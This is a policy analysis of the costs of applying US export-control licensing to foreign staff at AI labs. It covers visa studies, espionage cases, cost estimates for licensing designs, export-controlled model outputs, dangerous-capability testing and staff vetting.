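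NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) reports that employment at the foreign affiliates of firms dependent on skilled-worker visas grew 27 percent more than at other firms' affiliates. For each visa the government refused, multinationals hired 0.4 people abroad on average. The most globalized firms hired 0.9, replacing nearly every worker they could not bring in.

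Smaller firms have fewer alternatives. A Richmond Federal Reserve study found that companies that won the H-1B lottery had higher employment and revenue between 2020 and 2023 and were more likely to survive (Munis, 2026, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*). Because the lottery picks winners at random, this is fairly strong evidence that the visas themselves helped. Glennon similarly testified to the Senate Budget Committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants.

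AI labs have much more money than most start-ups. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, and OpenAI and Anthropic still increased their filings while Amazon, Google and Microsoft cut theirs. This suggests that the labs will pay a great deal for foreign researchers, but it is weak evidence of how much. The fee applied mainly to people coming from overseas, so many of the labs' applications may not have triggered it. (Federal courts disagreed about whether the fee was lawful.)

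The visa studies are only a rough guide to the effects of export controls. A lab can pay a visa fee and carry on, but it cannot pay to skip a license review. A firm usually cannot employ someone in the United States who lacks a required visa, but it can employ her without an export license if it keeps her away from certain files. Firms are likely to move her to less sensitive work, wait for the license, or prefer candidates who don't need one, as some space companies told the government they did in 2007.

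### Why moving researchers abroad doesn't solve the problem

A firm that cannot get a visa for an Indian engineer can employ him in Toronto instead, because visa limits apply to working in the United States. Export controls apply to the technology wherever it is sent, so they would still cover the controlled files a lab sent him in Toronto.

The lab would then have to check two transfers instead of one: the export to Canada and the release to an Indian citizen there. The June letter to Anthropic clearly applied to such a person because it covered foreign persons "wherever located", according to the essay reposted by Homeland Security Newswire.

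The move could help under a control that applies only to some countries, because the EAR would treat him as Canadian once he became a permanent resident of Canada. Getting permanent residence could take years, though, and it would make no difference under a worldwide control.

Glennon's estimate of 0.4 hires abroad per refused visa probably overstates how many controlled research jobs a lab could move abroad. The lab could hire people overseas for uncontrolled work, but researchers who want to work on the newest models may prefer a foreign competitor. Losing them to a competitor would hurt the United States more than having them work at an American company's foreign office.

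Even a few departures can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to work in China, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. One of those models reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's test after the June order. Sheehan and Zhuang do not attribute Yang's return to export controls.

Fewer Chinese researchers are leaving China. In the Carnegie Endowment data, the share of Chinese-educated authors working in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Carnegie suggests that better jobs at home and tighter American visa rules both contributed, but the data don't show how much each did. A Hoover Institution and Stanford study, reported in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), argues that visa curbs and export controls alone cannot close the talent gap because China now produces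 leading researchers who never studied or worked abroad. If so, restrictions on foreign staff deny China less expertise than they once would have, while American labs still lose those researchers.

### The case for treating nationality as a risk

In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device, according to *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI* (Goswami, 2026). OpenAI had found the device in a San Francisco conference room. It was plugged into the back of a television and could record audio and transfer data discreetly, according to *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (Daily Pakistan, 2026). By October 18 prosecutors had not charged him with espionage, though *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* (The Jerusalem Post) says the FBI was considering it.

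Palmer Luckey, head of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, again argued in response that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already written in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the issues in the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

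In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies in China, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of new and existing employees.

A separate argument is that a government can coerce even employees who are loyal to their lab, by threatening their relatives or making it hard for them to travel. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, China reportedly requires leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before going abroad. This shows that Beijing is willing to control AI researchers within its reach, but it is only indirect evidence that Beijing pressures those who work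 in California.

### The case against

Opponents mostly accept that espionage happens but think broad restrictions would do more harm. Matt Sheehan, Zhuang's co-author, argues that the benefits of Chinese talent far outweigh the risk. Helen Toner, then interim head of the research center CSET, said a wider crackdown was "seen as a real threat to US companies' edge in AI". Mulligan called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. As an OpenAI employee, she had an obvious interest in keeping foreign hiring easy.

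Hostility can drive people away even without legal restrictions. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, said he left Anthropic in 2025 for Google, another US company, partly because he disagreed with statements Anthropic's executives had made about China.

Nationality is also a weak predictor of theft. In 2025 authorities arrested an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider-threat division and accused him of trying to pass classified information to a foreign government (MCAC's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025)). He had a Top Secret clearance, which normally requires citizenship. Thieves can also come from outside the company. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system.

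Measuring how much nationality matters would take theft rates for foreign and American staff at comparable companies, not individual cases, and nobody in this debate cites such rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab employs 1,000 foreign persons and 3,000 US persons, and that one in 1,000 of the foreign persons and one in 5,000 of the US persons would steal its secrets. Barring foreign persons would remove one of the 1.6 expected thieves, or more than 60 percent of the risk, but it would also shut out 999 innocent people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one theft would do and how much the 999 contribute. If the two groups stole at the same rate, the ban would remove only a quarter of the risk.

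The legal category matches the risk of coercion especially poorly. A permanent resident with parents in Beijing needs no license, while a Canadian on a work visa with no ties to any hostile government would need one under a worldwide control. A license requirement for model weights also might not have stopped the alleged recording at OpenAI, because a person can record what is said in a meeting room without having access to the weights. The engineer worked on the product team, and the company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights or source code.

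Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose assessing individuals by risk instead of excluding foreign staff. This could consider family ties, finances and the sensitivity of the job, which a passport check misses. Individual vetting would still fail sometimes, as the arrest at the Defense Intelligence Agency suggests. A lab also cannot investigate someone's contacts with a foreign government very well by itself.

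The government has been inconsistent about which approach it prefers. Officials reportedly considered barring labs' foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected. In a memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter, the president instead told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. That help would be most useful to a lab before a researcher gets access to the weights. But a lab that requested it only for employees of certain national origins could face the same kind of discrimination claim as an employer that refuses to hire them.

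## Estimating the cost for an AI lab

Neither the labs nor the government seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost an AI lab to get licenses for its foreign staff. The closest official figure is BIS's estimate that paperwork for the 2025 rule would take the whole industry no more than 1,200 hours. That figure excludes the time researchers would lose, which would probably cost much more than the paperwork. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the cost of that lost time, although most of the inputs are guesses.

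### The formula and its inputs

Total cost = fixed program cost + licenses × (paperwork cost + days waiting × daily cost of the employee × share of work blocked) + cost of people denied or lost

The number of licenses is the number of people with access times the share who need a license. The wait is measured in calendar days, so an employee's daily cost is her annual cost divided by 365.

| Input | What it covers | Value | Basis |
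|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program cost | Export specialists, access systems, training, audits | $5 million a year | Assumed |
| People with access | Staff who use the controlled item | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Share needing licenses | Foreign persons whom the control covers | 25% | Assumed |
| Paperwork cost | Staff and lawyers' time on one application | $6,000 | Assumed |
| Days waiting | Time from application to decision | 60 | Sourced: BIS averaged 62 days in 2025 |
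| Annual cost per person | Pay, stock, benefits and overheads | $1 million | Assumed |
| Share of work blocked | The part of the job she cannot do without the license | 50% | Assumed |
| Cost of each person denied or lost | Recruiting a replacement, and the work lost meanwhile | $1 million | Assumed |

Only the waiting time comes from a published figure, an average that mostly covers shipments of goods. The fixed cost would pay for ten export specialists at $500,000 each, including their share of lawyers, software and training. Space companies spent about $270,000 per specialist on much the same things in 2006, when prices and salaries were lower.

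Some of the $5 million might not be a new expense. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA because foreign spies are targeting AI labs (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A lab that employs such people already has part of a control program.

The formula uses an employee's cost to estimate the value of her work. A lab presumably expects a researcher's work to be worth more than it pays her, so the formula probably understates the loss from each blocked day.

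### A lab with 1,000 people

If a quarter of a lab's 1,000 employees need licenses, the paperwork costs $1.5 million, at $6,000 for each of the 250 licenses. An employee who costs $1 million a year costs about $2,740 a day, so if she can't do half her work for 60 days, the lab loses about $82,000. For 250 people, the loss is about $20.5 million, nearly 14 times the cost of the paperwork.

Together, paperwork and waiting cost $22 million. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

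| Input | Low value | Paperwork and waiting | High value | Paperwork and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share needing licenses | 10% | $8.8 million | 50% | $44.1 million |
| Days waiting | 30 | $11.8 million | 120 | $42.6 million |
| Share of work blocked | 10% | $5.6 million | 100% | $42.6 million |
| Paperwork cost | $2,000 | $21.0 million | $20,000 | $25.5 million |

The formula multiplies the wait by the share of work blocked, so doubling either has the same effect on the estimate. The share of work blocked adds the most uncertainty, because its plausible range is the widest and nobody has measured it. A lab can find its foreign persons in its personnel records, and BIS publishes average waits, but only the lab's managers can judge how much of each job would stop. Far more of the job would stop for someone who tests the new model than for someone who writes code with it.

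The cost is $1.4 million if all three of these inputs take their low values and $167 million if they all take their high values. Any single figure for the cost of licensing an AI lab's staff therefore depends mostly on the assumptions behind it.

The $22 million also depends on everybody having to stop work the day the control begins, as the June order required of Anthropic's foreign staff. If BIS let existing employees keep their access while it reviewed their applications, the lab would pay only the $1.5 million for paperwork. A transition period would save more than any realistic improvement in processing times.

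Later years should be cheaper. Under two-year licenses, about 125 people would renew each year, which would cost $750,000 and involve no waiting if they applied early enough. Sixty new foreign hires would add about $5.3 million, for a total of roughly $6 million a year, excluding the fixed program. But if each license covered only one named model, as the June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a lab that trained three models a year would go through the whole process three times, for $66 million.

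The wait could also grow with the number of applicants. Deemed-export licenses covered about 660 people a year on average from 2004 to 2009, and four labs of this size would need licenses for 1,000. That is a small addition to the roughly 30,000 applications of all kinds that BIS handles, but reviewing a person's history is specialized work, and the same few officials might do most of it.

### Four ways to design the control

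The cost depends heavily on whom the control covers and how often the government refuses licenses. This estimate assumes that 250 of the lab's 1,000 people are foreign persons and that 100 of these are nationals of China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The 40 percent share is loosely based on the fact that about 39 percent of foreign-educated conference authors working in the United States in 2019 had Chinese degrees.

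| Design | Licenses sought | People refused | Paperwork and waiting | Cost of refusals | Total with fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption based on the employer's headquarters | 10 | 0 | $0.9 million | $0 | $5.9 million |
| Licenses for nationals of arms-embargoed countries only | 100 | 26 | $8.8 million | $26 million | $39.8 million |
| Licenses for all foreign persons | 250 | 29 | $22.0 million | $29 million | $56.0 million |
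| ITAR-style control | 150 | 101 | $13.2 million | $101 million | $119.2 million |

The ten licenses under the headquarters exemption are for contractors and visitors, whom the 2025 rule's exemption for permanent regular employees might not have covered. This design costs little because it imposes almost no requirements on the lab's own staff. It also gives the government almost no say in which of them can open the weights.

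The table uses a refusal rate of 26 percent for nationals of embargoed countries, which is the share of China-related applications that the government denied or returned in 2022. For everyone else, it uses the agencies' overall denial rates, 2 percent at BIS and 0.7 percent at DDTC. With these rates, refusals make up most of the cost, so exempting nationals of friendly countries saves only $16 million out of $56 million.

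The 26 percent figure is shaky because it mostly reflects goods and includes applications that BIS returned without a decision, some of which the applicant could correct and resubmit. If the government refused only five of the 100, licensing nationals of embargoed countries would cost about $19 million and licensing all foreign persons about $35 million.

Under an ITAR-style control, the lab would not apply for approval for the 100 people whom the State Department would probably refuse. That number may be low, because the ITAR also count former citizenships, which would put a Chinese-born Canadian in this group. The lab would pay about $162,000 in registration fees for the other approvals, which is trivial compared with losing a tenth of its technical staff.

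Researchers who are refused a license don't have to leave, and a large lab could move some of them to work that export controls don't cover. The $1 million estimate is probably too high for these researchers, but it is too low for someone who takes years of experience to a foreign competitor.

### Why weights are cheaper to protect than research

All these figures assume that 1,000 people need the controlled item. If the item is a file of model weights, this is far too many. Most researchers can use a model through internal tools that send requests to a server, without being able to copy the file. Those who study a model's internal workings do have to read the weights, but they can do so on a server that does not let them copy the file elsewhere.

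Suppose 40 people need to move or copy the weights, and ten of them are foreign persons. Ten licenses would cost about $0.9 million in paperwork and waiting. The lab could instead give those jobs to US persons and apply for no licenses. It would have to build and maintain the internal tools, but it has good reason to do that anyway, because the same tools protect the weights from outside hackers and American thieves.

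Research methods are harder to isolate than weights. They are in the training code, the records of failed experiments, the chat channels and the memories of people who attended meetings. A researcher who is not allowed to learn how the lab trains its models can do very little. If 90 percent of the work is blocked instead of half, licenses for 250 people would cost $38.5 million in paperwork and waiting, over 40 times the figure for weights.

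The formula also leaves out the time colleagues would lose. If the 750 US persons at this lab spent 1 percent of their time repeating meetings and checking who could see which document, that would cost another $7.5 million a year. Any new control on research would also be partly futile, because the foreign staff would already know the methods in use when it began.

The law makes research harder to control as well. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, says AI models, algorithms and training data may fall under export controls as software or technology. But it adds that controls on technology cover only information "required" for the controlled performance of a particular listed item. A general technique for training neural networks is not obviously required for any item now on the list.

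That could change if BIS listed the models themselves. Mayer Brown lawyers, writing on Mondaq, suggest that BIS could define the models of concern by their technical features and place them in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Information required to develop such a model could then become controlled technology, and the license requirement would cover the research as well as the finished model. They also note that the June letter, read broadly, could cover foreign employees who only develop or maintain AI infrastructure. Controls on research might be more vulnerable in court, because the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights.

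Some people want research restrictions because they would slow AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research, and cites as precedents the deemed-export rule and the limits that the ITAR placed on private cryptography until 1996. Both are real precedents for controlling knowledge. But people who want AI research to slow down would count a researcher's blocked days as part of the benefit, so the same formula would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

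### Answers that contain controlled technology

A lab's foreign staff may also receive controlled technology from a model that needs no license itself. The ITAR and the EAR both define controlled information by its content. A schematic for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer draws it or a model generates it, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out.

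The Law Reform Institute, which works on AI and export control law, tested whether models produce information that the ITAR controls. It worked with an expert who used to analyze classification requests for DDTC. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that the testers thought the ITAR would likely control. Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, so they may have been wrong. The institute also keeps the categories secret so that others can't use them as a guide, which prevents outsiders from checking its classifications.

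Many answers repeat public information and so need no license. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving those instructions to one person does not make them public.

Just Security argues that the company that develops and deploys a closed model is the exporter of the model's answers. The argument is most convincing when the users are the lab's own employees, because the lab decides who can use its internal models, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so a lab could be liable even if an employee got the information by accident.

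An expert can take hours to decide whether technical information is controlled, so checking every answer would be expensive. If each of 1,000 employees made 50 requests a day and an expert spent only one hour on each answer, at $100 an hour, the lab would pay $5 million a day.

Khawam and Schnabel recommend that labs record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, not just who opened which file. Storing these records is affordable, and a small team could review the riskiest ones. The records would also reveal violations a lab would otherwise miss, and the lab would then have to decide whether to disclose them.

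### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A model is most likely to give export-controlled answers in tests designed to elicit them. Before releasing a model, labs check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask it to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols and discuss weapon ideas at length, and they record how easily they can get around its safeguards.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) says that the questions, answers and test reports may all be controlled. A Canadian who writes questions about making ricin could receive technology controlled under the EAR. A British colleague who sees a protocol for weaponizing anthrax could receive technical data controlled under the ITAR. One round of testing might therefore need several authorizations from two agencies.

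The EAR restrict foreign testers less than the ITAR do. They require no license to share certain biological technologies with people from members of the Australia Group, 43 participants that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, which lets many European and Canadian testers start work immediately. The ITAR require DDTC's approval for almost every foreign tester, because the exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia don't cover biological agents.

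Approval can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their tests within weeks. If a lab had eight foreign testers and all of them stopped work for 60 days, paperwork and waiting would cost about $1.4 million. Delaying the model's release until they could start would cost far more. At Anthropic's May 2026 revenue rate of $47 billion a year, a new model that raised revenue by 5 percent would bring in about $193 million every 30 days. A 30-day delay would cost the company that amount in sales, unless customers waited and bought later.

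A lab facing those numbers will almost certainly test without the foreign specialists. The test will then be less thorough. The formula can't put a dollar figure on that loss, and the public bears the consequences if the testers miss something.

Labs can avoid part of this problem by applying early. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a permanent member of the testing team might need to wait only once. Applying early helps less with an outside specialist the lab brings in for a single model.

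In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed a broader solution (Lehane, 2025). BIS and DDTC would either give general authorizations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or confirm that labs need none. Vetted staff could then do the tests without "a lengthy license approval process". OpenAI benefits from lighter regulation and gave no figures for past delays, but the request suggests that at least one lab considers the obstacle real.

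Bloomfield and colleagues want narrower exemptions, possibly limited to approved organizations and to foreign persons from low-risk countries, with screening, record-keeping and audits. Such an exemption would eliminate most of the wait for a Canadian tester but would not shorten it for a Chinese one. They also see some value in the present liability, because a developer that could be held responsible for giving controlled biological information to foreign users has a reason to test its models carefully.

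### Vetting by the sensitivity of the job

Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs match the depth of a background check to the harm a person could do. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government restriction lists. They would ask people who query unreleased models or run tests on cyberattacks and weapons about their contacts abroad. The few who could copy raw weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest review, including checks that continue after hiring.

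The questions about contacts have a basis in existing law. Section 126.18 of ITAR, which applies to employees of foreign companies, covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. For the most sensitive jobs, the lab could adapt the government's security clearance guidelines.

Suppose the lab spends $2 million on vetting: $5,000 for each of 240 people in the middle group and $20,000 for each of the 40 who can copy weights. If the government then required licenses only for the ten foreign persons among those 40, the lab would need 240 fewer licenses and save about $21 million in paperwork and waiting.

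Almost all of that saving depends on the government, because a lab cannot waive a license requirement by vetting its staff. Under another order like the one in June, it would pay for both vetting and licensing. As long as no such control is in force, vetting is an extra expense that adds some security but does little to reduce licensing.

Chinese nationals would still need individual licenses for technology controlled under the EAR, because no license exception comparable to those for partner countries covers them. Khawam and Schnabel write that each application covers one person, though BIS's guidelines have allowed several names on one form. Grouping people would reduce the paperwork but not the wait. For ITAR data, Khawam and Schnabel expect labs to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons tests.

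California law is another obstacle to vetting. An employer that buys an investigative report on a worker must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the worker request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. That would make vetting easier, but employees could no longer easily correct mistakes in their files.

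A lab that asks about foreign contacts may also be sorting people by national origin, even if its questions never mention origin. A researcher who grew up in China is much more likely to have family there than one who grew up in Ohio, and a lab that restricts her for calling her parents could face a national-origin discrimination claim. The lab can reduce this risk by vetting people by job title instead of passport, if it asks everyone in the same job the same questions, including US citizens.

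### The government's offer to help

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave security agencies 120 days, or until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared intelligence on threats and joint security exercises.

Free vetting would save the lab in the illustration at most $2 million, but the government's information could be worth more than that, because a company has no access to classified reports about whom a foreign intelligence service has approached. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation about access, which could also reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules.

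The memorandum does not connect vetting to export licenses, and it is not addressed to Commerce, which issues deemed-export licenses. An engineer whom the intelligence agencies had cleared could therefore still wait 60 days for BIS to examine the same career history. The memorandum does not require BIS to accept the earlier review or use it to decide faster, but if BIS did either, the largest cost in the estimate could fall.

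The offer is also uncertain. The memorandum depends on funding from Congress and sets no deadline for completing a review. It also creates no enforceable rights, so neither a lab nor a researcher could insist on a review. If a lab kept 250 people away from half their work for 60 days while it waited for the government's opinion, it would lose $20.5 million, the same amount as if it were waiting for licenses.

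Agencies may not have enough people to do the work. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon already checks the professors it funds for ties to China, and that a watchdog criticized the checks as understaffed. The Pentagon's answer was to use AI for part of the checking. Experts warned that AI could misunderstand research partnerships and miss real espionage unless people made the final decision.

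### The reply from security advocates

Security advocates can fairly object that this estimate includes the cost of a control but not the cost of a theft. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" that companies and the government must guard against, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

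Whether licensing is worth its cost depends heavily on how much damage a theft would do. Licensing all foreign persons costs $56 million in the illustration. If a theft would do $5 billion of damage, licensing has to lower the chance of a theft that year by a little over one percentage point to be worth its cost. If the damage would be $500 million, it has to lower the chance by 11 points. Nobody has a reliable figure for the damage, and people who worry about weapons or China's military may reasonably put it far above $5 billion.

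The control also has to stop the people who would steal. The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. That makes him a US person under export law, so none of the four designs would have required a license for him. The Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit China is a better example for the advocates, but a license review looks mainly at a person's past and could easily miss someone who starts working for a foreign company after getting access.

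Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that even without stealing a model, spies can learn what a lab is working on and who its partners are. Her concern is realistic, because prosecutors say OpenAI staff discussed proprietary research, product plans and dealings with the government in the room where the recorder was hidden.

This concern is also the most expensive to address with licenses. Ten licenses might cover the foreign staff who can copy the weights, but keeping foreign staff out of conversations about research would affect nearly everyone at the lab. Searching executive conference rooms for recording devices would cost much less and work against thieves of any nationality.
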